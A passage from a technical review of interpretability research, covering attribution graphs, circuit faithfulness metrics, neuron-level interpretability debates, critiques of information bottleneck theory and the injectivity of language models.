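A circuit made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks may be hard to interpret, because each of these parts can have many unrelated roles. Neurons, the single entries in the long vector inside a feed-forward block, are smaller units, but many of them also respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

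In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) get around this by building a replacement model. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward blocks using a much larger set of units called features. Training penalises activity, so only about a hundred features are active for each token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. One feature might respond to "digital", and another might make answers that begin with "D" more likely.

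In an 18-layer model, the replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts, after the researchers excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. For each prompt they study, they therefore build a corrected version that gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. They add error terms, which make up the difference between the features' output and the real one, and hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original model.

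Fixing those values also makes the arithmetic simple. The effect of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is

edge weight = activation of s × connection strength from s to t

and the total input to t is the sum of the edge weights that lead into it. If one feature has an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 0.6, and another has 1 and −0.4, their edge weights are 1.2 and −0.4, and t receives 0.8. The attribution graph consists of these edges, with the prompt's tokens, active features, error terms and possible output tokens as nodes.

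The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". Three main paths in the graph run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's initial to features that promote "DAG". To test this, the researchers set the features for one word to the negative of their original values, and the features for its initial weakened as the graph predicted. They also tested the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which one path computes the answer's last digit and others estimate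 its size. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning, with 6 added to 6, predicts 92.

These checks matter because two models can produce the same output on a prompt for different reasons. Error terms need particular caution because they have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show where they came from. In the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of the published examples come from that quarter. Despite this limitation, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the method in work introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

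### Using graphs to find reasoning errors

An attribution graph might be useful even to someone who can't interpret every node. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to predict whether each step in a model's written reasoning was correct. They replaced the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders, built a graph for every step and reduced each graph to summary statistics, such as the number of active features and how densely they connect. A classifier learned from these statistics to separate correct steps from incorrect ones.

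They compared it with measures computed from the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of the most likely token. The scores below use the same ranking measure as Huang and colleagues' study, and guessing scores 0.5 on that measure.

| Task | Attribution graphs | Best output-only measure |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 |
| True-or-false expressions | 0.759 | 0.588 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.702 | 0.626 |

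Zhao and colleagues also trained probes on the model's average activations. These probes are a fairer comparison for the graphs than the output-only measures, which needed no training, but they scored only about 0.54 on arithmetic. The connections between features evidently contain a signal that the average activations miss. The researchers also corrected some faulty steps by changing individual features, so at least part of what the graphs pick up affects the answer.

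The method is far from practical as an error detector. If set to catch 95% of the errors, it would also flag 37% of the correct arithmetic steps and 80% of the correct school maths steps. The patterns that signal an error differ between tasks, and Zhao and colleagues consider the method too expensive for routine use. The baselines also omit the most obvious behavioural method, having a stronger model read the reasoning. The researchers used that method to produce most of their labels for the school maths problems, and human reviewers checked a substantial subset. The results therefore show that graphs are a better sign of error than a model's own confidence, but not that outputs lack the information needed to find the errors.

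### How the choice of ablation changes the score

A faithfulness score depends on how researchers remove the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
- which value to substitute;
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some;
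- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to an altered one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

Among seven earlier studies, no two made the same six choices. Seemingly minor changes to these choices often led to significantly different scores for existing circuits, including the one for the Mary task.

Wang and colleagues, for example, describe the Mary circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by keeping whole heads and ablating the others. Information could still pass between any two heads in the circuit, even if the diagram shows no connection between them. The 87% is therefore evidence that these heads are nearly sufficient, but not that the connections in the diagram are.

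Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the same circuits twice, once keeping only the edges that ACDC had selected and once keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second, looser test. Their task and models were different, so the figure can't be applied to the Mary circuit, but a score from the looser test is weak evidence for a particular set of edges.

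Miller and colleagues argue that the kind of ablation partly defines the task, and they don't single out one kind as correct. Because mean ablation preserves the signal that some name comes next, the Mary circuit only has to determine which name. If Wang and colleagues had set the other heads to zero, the circuit would also have had to supply that signal. On this view, two different scores for one circuit can both be right because they measure performance on different tasks. The problem arises when a researcher reports a score without saying which task it measures.

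### Different circuits for the same task

More than one explanation may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits inside this network reproduced its behaviour without error, and the researchers found several consistent interpretations of what the neurons in a given circuit computed.

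They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might implement it. An algorithm can compute XOR as "at least one is true, but not both", or as "the first is true and the second false, or the reverse", and these have different intermediate steps. To test whether the neurons implemented a given algorithm, the researchers changed one of its intermediate values, made the matching change to the neurons and compared the outputs. Two different algorithms passed with perfect scores, and each matched the network in more than one place.

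XOR has only four possible inputs, so rival explanations can make different predictions on very few inputs. A language model can receive far more, but it also has far more parts that could match an explanation. The experiment proves that more than one explanation can pass these tests, but it doesn't show how many would pass for a typical language-model circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could give up on uniqueness and judge explanations by whether they help predict or control the network, much as Williams and colleagues propose.

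Circuits can also change with the inputs used to find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which the circuits for individual Mary-type prompts fell into distinct families. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a simpler task in their own experiment. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again and must continue with D. They kept the task fixed but drew the tokens from one of four bands, ranging from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

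The circuits for different bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits, and the models seem to copy rare and common tokens by the same method. Edges found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands did not disrupt the copying.

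The researchers conclude that ACDC selects one of many interchangeable sets of edges. If either of two edges can do a job, a small difference in the data may decide which one the method removes. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models that used different components to copy from the prompt and to recall a memorised answer. The tests distinguished the two. The researchers only compared connections between whole components, so they could have missed differences at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

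This is a good reply to the worry that different wiring diagrams imply different explanations, since two sets of edges that carry out the same computation can both belong to a correct explanation. It helps less with Méloux and colleagues' other result, because two algorithms with different intermediate steps can't both be the one procedure that the network follows.

### Circuits in ordinary neurons

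Avoiding replacement models can also reduce the number of rival explanations, because their features depend on how the transcoder was trained. Arora and colleagues traced circuits directly in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B as it matched verbs to their subjects, as in "The parents are". Earlier studies had mostly used the output of a feed-forward block, which combines the activations of its neurons. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method as well, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

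Lindsey and colleagues used transcoder features to find a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They identified 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions, which fell into the same six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital. It is encouraging that the two methods found similar steps in different models, though Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for when they chose the 23 neurons.

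In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons never needed untangling. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. The essay also revisits a famous neuron, from an early image model, that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Among the sceptics quoted in the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford University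 considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models is currently understood.

In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) gave better evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so circuits can be large even when their neurons are readable.

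Size may be the greater obstacle. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support Cammarata's essay with experiments on how few neurons a model needs. Replying on the forum LessWrong with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that those results come from one model and extends the test to 23. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep predictions almost unchanged falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons for each token, because it has so many more in total. Arora and colleagues also accept that a reasonably full circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they tested connections as well as neurons, their verb circuits needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

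A complete account of a network's parts is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs. The team now favours research likely to help with safety within 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### What a circuit leaves out

Attribution graphs show what information moves between tokens but not why it moves, because the method holds the attention weights fixed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In the "DAG" example, "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that its real effect is on where the model attends. For the Mary sentence, a graph with fixed attention could show the name movers copying "Mary" to the final position, but it would miss the S-inhibition heads' main contribution, which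 is to stop the name movers from attending to "John". Wang and colleagues' circuit includes that step but omits the feed-forward blocks.

A circuit also leaves out whatever stays the same between the two inputs being compared. The Mary circuit, for example, doesn't explain how the model determines that a name should come next. It also omits information that the task doesn't require. The vector at "to" might encode that the scene is a store, which could affect the rest of the story, but no test of the circuit would reveal it.

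A flow account isn't tied to one task. It aims to include all of this and to treat the information a connection carries as part of the explanation from the start. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to learn that the attention heads in their circuit pass on a position more than a name. The information may also be more stable than the edges that carry it, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found different sets of edges but interchangeable activations. If that holds for other tasks, researchers who disagree about which edges belong in a circuit could still agree about what information reaches each part of the network.

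## Mutual information at each layer: the information bottleneck account

The information bottleneck theory of deep learning starts with information, whereas researchers who study circuits start with components and then work out what information those components pass on. The theory treats each layer as a whole and measures, in bits, how much the layer's activations reveal about the input and how much they reveal about the right answer. Its supporters hoped these two numbers would explain why networks generalise, meaning they do well on inputs absent from their training data.

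### The bottleneck objective

In 1999, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a method for compressing one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. Let X be the input, Y the right answer and T a compressed version of X, such as the activations of one layer. The method looks for the T with the lowest value of

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

Each bit that T keeps about the input raises this score by 1, and each bit about the answer lowers the score by β. So β is the most bits about the input worth keeping to gain one bit about the answer.

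The four versions of the Mary prompt provide a small example. The input contains two bits, the order of the names and the identity of the giver, and the answer depends only on the giver. If β is 5, a layer that keeps both bits scores 2 − 5 = −3, a layer that keeps only the giver scores 1 − 5 = −4, and a layer that keeps nothing scores 0. The layer that keeps only the giver has the lowest score, which is the best.

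T is a sufficient statistic if it retains everything that X reveals about Y, and a minimal sufficient statistic if it also retains as little else as possible. In the example, the giver is a minimal sufficient statistic for the answer. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) argued in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* that a deep network should ideally learn approximations of minimal sufficient statistics. On this view, each layer compresses the previous layer's output until little is left beyond the answer.

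### The information plane

The information plane is a graph with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. At any moment in training, each layer is one point on the graph. A layer moves up when it gains information about the answer and left when it loses information about the input.

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) traced these movements in networks small enough to run on every possible input. The inputs were the 4,096 patterns of 12 on-off values, all equally likely, so they had 12 bits of entropy. There were two possible labels. Between input and output, the network had layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, each applying tanh, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

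To measure information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only each activation's bin. Two patterns counted as indistinguishable at a layer if their activations fell into the same bin at every neuron in it. For example, a layer that sorted the patterns into eight equal groups would have 3 bits of measured information about the input.

Early in training, the layers quickly gained information about the label, and afterwards they slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that training has a short fitting phase followed by a long compression phase. They also concluded that compression results from randomness in the training procedure and helps to explain why deep networks generalise.

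The link between compression and generalisation is plausible. A layer that keeps all 12 bits puts each of the 4,096 patterns in its own group, so knowing one pattern's label doesn't help predict another's. If a layer keeps only 3 bits, the patterns fall into about eight groups, and a few labelled examples from each may be enough to predict the rest.

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, computes each change to the weights from a small random sample of the data. At first, most samples push the weights in roughly the same direction. Once the network makes few errors, the pushes vary so much between samples that the weights move mostly at random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this random movement maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once a layer's activations are known, without raising the training error. Higher H(X|T) means lower mutual information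 between the input and the layer.

### Minimal sufficient statistics as explanations

The theory can also be interpreted through the philosopher Wesley Salmon's account of statistical explanation. In his account, an explanation divides the cases into classes with different probabilities of the outcome until no further division would change those probabilities. The result is a homogeneous partition. Dividing the Mary prompts by giver produces two classes, and the answer is certain within each. Dividing them further by the order of the names doesn't change the probabilities, so the order is not part of the explanation.

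Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, proves that homogeneous partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics. A layer that reached the bottleneck theory's ideal, a minimal sufficient statistic, would therefore sort its inputs into exactly the classes that Salmon's kind of explanation requires. This gives a clear sense in which measuring mutual information could explain something.

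Such an explanation is statistical, not causal. A falling barometer indicates that a storm is more likely but doesn't cause it. Salmon later developed a causal theory of explanation. The partition also describes how labels depend on inputs in the data. It describes the network only if the network's layers come close to the ideal, and checking this requires measuring I(X;T).

### Why the true value is usually infinite

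Most networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. Knowing X therefore leaves no uncertainty about T, which means that H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T), the entropy of the activations. If the activations vary continuously, this entropy is generally infinite. For example, someone who knew tanh(wX) exactly could recover X to any number of decimal places, and each further place adds about 3.3 bits.

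With a finite list of inputs, I(X;T) is finite but uninformative. With tanh neurons and almost any weights, no two of the 4,096 patterns produce exactly the same activations, so the true I(X;T) is 12 bits in every hidden layer throughout training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the rises and falls in the original plots must be estimation errors, not changes in mutual information.

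Any other value comes from bins or noise that the researcher adds for the calculation. The network uses neither, so nothing about it determines the bin width or the amount of noise. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) use a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another to show how much this choice matters. Halving the first weight and doubling the second leaves every output unchanged, so both versions generalise equally well. But the value between the two weights is half as large, so noise of a fixed size obscures more of it and the measured information falls.

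Binned estimates of mutual information can violate the data processing inequality. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) describes a network in which a layer of two neurons appeared to have less information about the input than the layer of twelve neurons after it. This can happen because two neurons have far fewer combinations of bins than twelve.

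### How bins produce a compression phase

Saxe and colleagues explain the curves with a single neuron. Its input X follows a standard normal distribution, and its activation is h = tanh(wX), where w is a weight. T is the bin that h falls into, out of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Since X determines T,

I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of bin i. If the bin runs from a to b, then

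pᵢ = Φ(tanh⁻¹(b)/w) − Φ(tanh⁻¹(a)/w)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The top bin, for example, starts at 14/15. Since tanh⁻¹(14/15) is about 1.684, an input lands there if X is greater than 1.684/w.

| Weight w | Inputs in the two outermost bins | Binned information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 2.64 bits |
| 1 | 9.2% | 4.88 bits |
| 100 | 98.7% | 1.15 bits |

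At w = 0.1, the activations stay close to zero. The two middle bins each receive about 25% of the inputs, the next two 16% each and the next two 7% each, so six of the 30 bins receive nearly all the inputs. At w = 1, the activations spread over the whole range. Every bin receives between 2.7% and 4.7% of the inputs, and the mutual information is close to its maximum for 30 bins, log₂ 30 ≈ 4.91 bits. At w = 100, the neuron is saturated, meaning that nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1. The outermost bins receive 49.3% each, so T indicates little more than whether X is positive.

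Weights usually start small and grow during training. A tanh network needs this growth to compute much more than a linear function, because small weights keep the inputs to tanh near zero, where it is almost a straight line. Training therefore moves the neuron down the table. Its measured information rises and then falls, although the exact activation still determines X at every stage.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is more common in practice. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Half of the inputs in this example give an activation of zero, whatever the weight. The activations from the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows, because ReLU has no upper limit. With the same bin width as before, the measured information is about 1.1 bits at w = 0.1, 3.3 bits at w = 1 and 6.8 bits at w = 100. Each further doubling of the weight adds about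 half a bit.

The position of the bins matters as much as the activation function. Saxe and colleagues also tried bins of equal width in wX instead of tanh(wX), which gives many narrow output bins near −1 and 1. With these bins, the neuron's measured information kept rising as the weight grew. When they used the same binning on the original tanh network, compression disappeared from most of its layers.

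### Testing the three claims

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the fitting and compression phases using Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU and used 100 bins to cover the full range of activations. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast in larger networks that classified MNIST handwritten digits, and with two other methods of estimating information. Softsign, which levels off at both ends but more gently than tanh, produced modest compression, while softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, produced none.

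To test whether compression is linked to generalisation, the researchers used linear networks, whose neurons apply no non-linear function. For these networks, I(X;T) has an exact formula once the researchers have chosen how much noise to add, so the results can't be due to a poor estimate. One linear network generalised well and another overfitted badly, matching its training examples much better than new ones, but neither compressed. A tanh network that learned from only 30% of the patterns did compress, but it overfitted modestly. Together with the original tanh network, which compressed and generalised, these cases cover all four combinations of compressing or not and generalising well or not. They show that good generalisation doesn't generally require compression and that compression doesn't guarantee it, though compression might still help in particular networks.

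Saxe and colleagues tested whether randomness causes compression by removing it. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each weight update from the entire training set, and the tanh networks compressed as much as before. The change from consistent to erratic updates, which was supposed to trigger compression, also occurred in networks that never compressed.

They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random wandering makes it uncertain which weights a training run will end with. But H(X|T) measures uncertainty about the input to a single network whose weights are fixed, and there is no general reason why uncertainty about the weights should produce uncertainty about the input.

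Their last experiment, the most relevant to information flow, used a linear network with 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the right answer and 70 were noise. The network's total information about the input never showed a compression phase. But when the researchers measured the two groups separately, information about the relevant inputs rose, while information about the irrelevant ones rose briefly and then fell. The fall happened while the network was still fitting the data, not in a later phase. Because the total can hide this kind of loss, researchers who want to find out what a layer discards have to specify which part of the input they mean.

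### A dispute over estimation

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded while the critique was still under public review. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) recounts that they titled their response "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that did go through both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried other estimators and still found no compression with ReLU. Noshad and colleagues later applied a new estimator to Saxe and colleagues' ReLU counterexample and observed both phases.

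Neither side fully persuaded the other. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), reprints the original study and still describes two distinct phases, with compression in each layer.

In ordinary tanh networks, the true value of I(X;T) is either infinite or constant, so a better estimator can't settle the question. Geiger adds that results from different estimators aren't directly comparable, because the estimators measure different quantities under the same name. Other researchers have therefore changed the networks so that I(X;T) is finite and can vary.

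### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use. The noise is part of what the network computes, so I(X;T) is finite and the data processing inequality holds. A little noise hardly affects performance, and a network for MNIST made about 50 errors on average with or without it.

They illustrate compression with one noisy tanh neuron and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 have one label, and 3 has the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output apart from the noise, and the information is zero. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart. If all four became distinguishable, the information would be 2 bits. The outputs for −3, −1 and 1 then reach the bottom of the tanh curve one after another and merge. The information would be 1.5 bits after two had merged and 0.81 bits after all three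 had. So this neuron compresses by making inputs with the same label indistinguishable.

A noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's tanh network behaved similarly. Its information rose as the activations spread out and fell as they clustered, and it classified 97% of new patterns correctly. Compression can therefore be real in a network that has a way to lose information.

Compression did not improve generalisation in this experiment. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a second version of the network with a constraint on the weights that kept most neurons from saturating. Compression almost disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly to 98%. In the first version, the error measure on new patterns began to worsen after about 3,200 passes through the training data, while two layers were still compressing. This comparison involves only two networks, and the constraint may have helped for reasons unrelated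 to information.

The study also shows, contrary to Saxe and colleagues, that compression does not require saturation. Leaky ReLU never saturates, because it divides negative numbers by ten instead of setting them to zero. A small noisy network with this function still compressed when training pushed its activations into clusters. A linear version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network also compressed.

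Clusters also form in deterministic networks, where the activations move closer together without becoming identical. They then occupy fewer bins, so the binned measure falls. According to Goldfeld and colleagues, the original experiments had detected this clustering. Geiger calls it geometric compression, to distinguish it from a real loss of information. The distinction matters for any account of information flow because later layers cannot use information that has been lost, but could in principle separate activations that have only moved closer together.

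Binning is unreliable even as a measure of clustering in larger networks. Goldfeld and colleagues applied it to a deterministic image network trained on MNIST, with only two bins per neuron. Almost all of the 10,000 test images still had their own combination of bins, so the measured information stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits throughout training. Distances between activations revealed more, showing that after one pass through the training data, images of the same digit were already closer together in the last two layers than images of different digits.

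The number of samples needed to measure mutual information properly in a noisy network grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. Goldfeld and colleagues would have needed four billion samples for the small 12-input network to guarantee an error of no more than 10% on the scale of their plots. They used four million and checked that adding more did not change the result.

### Exact values in coarse networks

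Lorenzen and colleagues made the bins part of the network by rounding each activation to one of 256 values before passing it to the next layer, during both training and use. Engineers already use this technique to run networks on phones. Because the network itself computes with the rounded values, a researcher can calculate I(X;T) exactly by running all 4,096 patterns and counting how often each combination of values occurs.

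They trained tanh and ReLU versions of the original network 50 times each. In both, the output layer had a fitting phase and then a compression phase. The last hidden layer of the tanh network also compressed, but the earlier layers' mutual information with the input stayed close to its maximum of 12 bits almost from the start. No hidden layer of the ReLU network showed a clear compression phase. Binning therefore does not fully explain the original result, but the critics were right that the result does not hold for every network.

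The exact method is also of limited use for wide layers, because a layer loses information only if training drives different inputs to the same state, and this becomes less likely as layers get wider. Even the layer with three neurons has 256³, or nearly 17 million, possible states for only 4,096 inputs. On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues found slight compression in a ReLU network that narrowed to two neurons, but its accuracy was only about 90%. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95%, and all their layers except the last kept practically all the information about the input. The researchers conclude that the exact measure is a limited tool for analysing deep learning. Layers in language models are much wider still, which is a reason to doubt that they lose much information about their input.

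### When the input determines the label

Another difficulty would remain even with perfect measurements. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) examines tasks in which each input has exactly one correct label. Most classification datasets are like this, if only because the same input rarely appears twice.

In such tasks, no value of β makes a compromise between compression and prediction the single best option under the bottleneck objective. The giver in the Mary prompts determines the answer, so a layer that keeps only the giver scores 1 − β. A noisy layer with 0.19 bits about the giver scores 0.19 × (1 − β), and an empty layer scores 0. If β is less than 1, keeping the whole answer is best, and if β is greater than 1, keeping nothing is best. At exactly 1, all three layers score 0.

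Optimal solutions can also be trivial. A layer that copies the answer half the time and is otherwise blank has half a bit of information about the input and half a bit about the answer, the best possible result for a layer limited to half a bit about the input. But it is not a useful summary. This limits what follows from Räz's equivalence, because only a layer that keeps the whole answer and nothing else corresponds to a homogeneous partition. An optimal trade-off is therefore not enough to make a layer explanatory.

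Kolchinsky and colleagues also show that the layers of an accurate classifier can't each strike a different balance between compression and prediction. If the output contains nearly all the information about the label, the data processing inequality implies that every earlier layer does too, so the layers can differ only in how much other information they keep.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby partly avoid these problems by making the relation between patterns and labels noisy in their experiment. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the problems return in approximate form when the pattern almost determines the label. Results from an artificial task that suits the theory may therefore not carry over well to ordinary image classification.

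### A bottleneck that measures synergy

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, try to rescue the theory by changing what it measures. They use synergy, the information that several features provide jointly but not separately. For N input features,

synergy = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σ [I(Xᵢ;Y) + I(X₋ᵢ;Y)]

where Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ stands for all the others. For two on-off values that reveal the answer only together, the joint information is 1 bit and the separate terms are all zero, so the synergy is 1 bit. If both values are copies of the answer, the result is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1, which indicates redundancy.

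Westphal and colleagues' objective still rewards information about the label, but it replaces I(X;T) with a term for how the input features combine to produce correct outputs. This term fell during training in networks with tanh, ReLU and three other activation functions, whereas the standard measure fell only with tanh. They report similarly consistent patterns in larger image networks and in BERT, a language model they trained further for specific tasks.

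They support the link with generalisation by comparing image networks with 20 to 110 layers, trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. The more a network's predictions depended on the combination of image and random change, the smaller the gap between its performance on training images and on new ones (correlation −0.79). The comparison covers only one family of networks on one dataset, and depth or some other property might account for both the dependence and the smaller gap.

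The theoretical argument is also incomplete. If the total information in the output stays the same, more synergy means that the sum of the information about the image alone and the information about the random changes alone must fall. Each of them doesn't have to fall, although both did in the researchers' artificial example.

Westphal and colleagues still use bins, because better estimators would be too slow and unstable to run throughout training. Their method also gives one information plane per training run instead of one per layer, so it can't show how information passes from one layer to the next, though it may be a useful measure of how a network learns.

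### Training and generalisation

The fitting phase is the most common finding in this literature, but it too depends on how researchers measure information. If each input produces different activations, every hidden layer contains all the available information about the label before training begins. The binned measure rises because training arranges the activations so that coarse bins can separate the labels. In the output layer, the rise reflects real learning, because a network can't classify accurately unless its outputs carry information about the labels.

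Results on compression are more mixed. Of the 20 studies in Geiger's review, 6 observed it, 5 did not and 9 had inconsistent results. Shwartz-Ziv co-authored one of the negative studies, which examined theoretical networks of infinite width. Because the studies used different estimators, these counts don't measure support for a single hypothesis. The random starting weights can also determine whether the measured information rises, falls or does both. The results do support a narrower description of training. Some networks gather inputs with the same label into clusters as they learn, especially in their last layers, and the output layer often compresses as the network becomes more confident.

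The account is much weaker as an explanation of generalisation. Geiger finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. The main support comes from studies in which compression in the output layer accompanied better performance on new data. But a confident network has less varied outputs, so this compression could be a by-product of successful learning.

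Some mathematical results also guarantee a small gap between performance on training data and on new data when information about the input is low. Westphal and colleagues cite a recent one by Kawaguchi and colleagues. A network with high I(X;T) may still generalise well for other reasons, and the guarantee is of no use when I(X;T) is infinite.

The clearest evidence that compression isn't required comes from invertible networks, which can classify images well even though the input can be reconstructed exactly from their hidden layers. The last invertible layer and the original pixels are the same when measured by mutual information, but a simple classifier can read the label more easily from that layer. Usable information captures this difference.

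## Whether language models lose information about their input

Ordinary language models are not designed to be invertible, and several of their steps can turn different vectors into the same result. For example, the rescaling step discards a vector's overall size, and an attention head combines many value vectors into one weighted sum. One might therefore expect a model to lose much of the information in its input before it predicts the next word.

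Two studies reach seemingly opposite conclusions about whether language models lose information about their input. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that standard language models almost never lose any. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking et al., 2026) describes training as lossy compression, like turning a recording into an MP3 file.

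### Why two prompts almost never share a state

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou and colleagues study the function that maps a prompt to its last-token state, which is the last token's vector after the final layer. The rescaling step isn't injective on all possible vectors, but a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts. The function is injective on these prompts unless two of them collide, meaning that they produce exactly the same state.

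For two prompts s and s′ and a model with weights θ, let r be the last-token state and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) is zero. The proof relies on h being real-analytic, which means that near every point a power series gives its exact value. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are the functions that a standard transformer builds from them. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

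Suppose a network has a single weight w, and two prompts give the states w and w². The states are equal only if w is 0 or 1. If someone draws w at random from a continuous range, the probability of drawing either value is zero.

One setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different last states is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens, switching off the blocks works, because the last state is then just the last token's vector plus its position vector. If the first difference comes earlier, one attention head can be set to attend almost entirely to that position and copy its token. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so all their collision sets together still have measure zero. Random starting weights therefore give every prompt a different last state with probability one.

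The probability that the weights lie in a collision set stays at zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Each step changes the weights θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training error and η is the step size. This map can stretch and bend a region of possible weights, but it is locally reversible outside a set of measure zero, so it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

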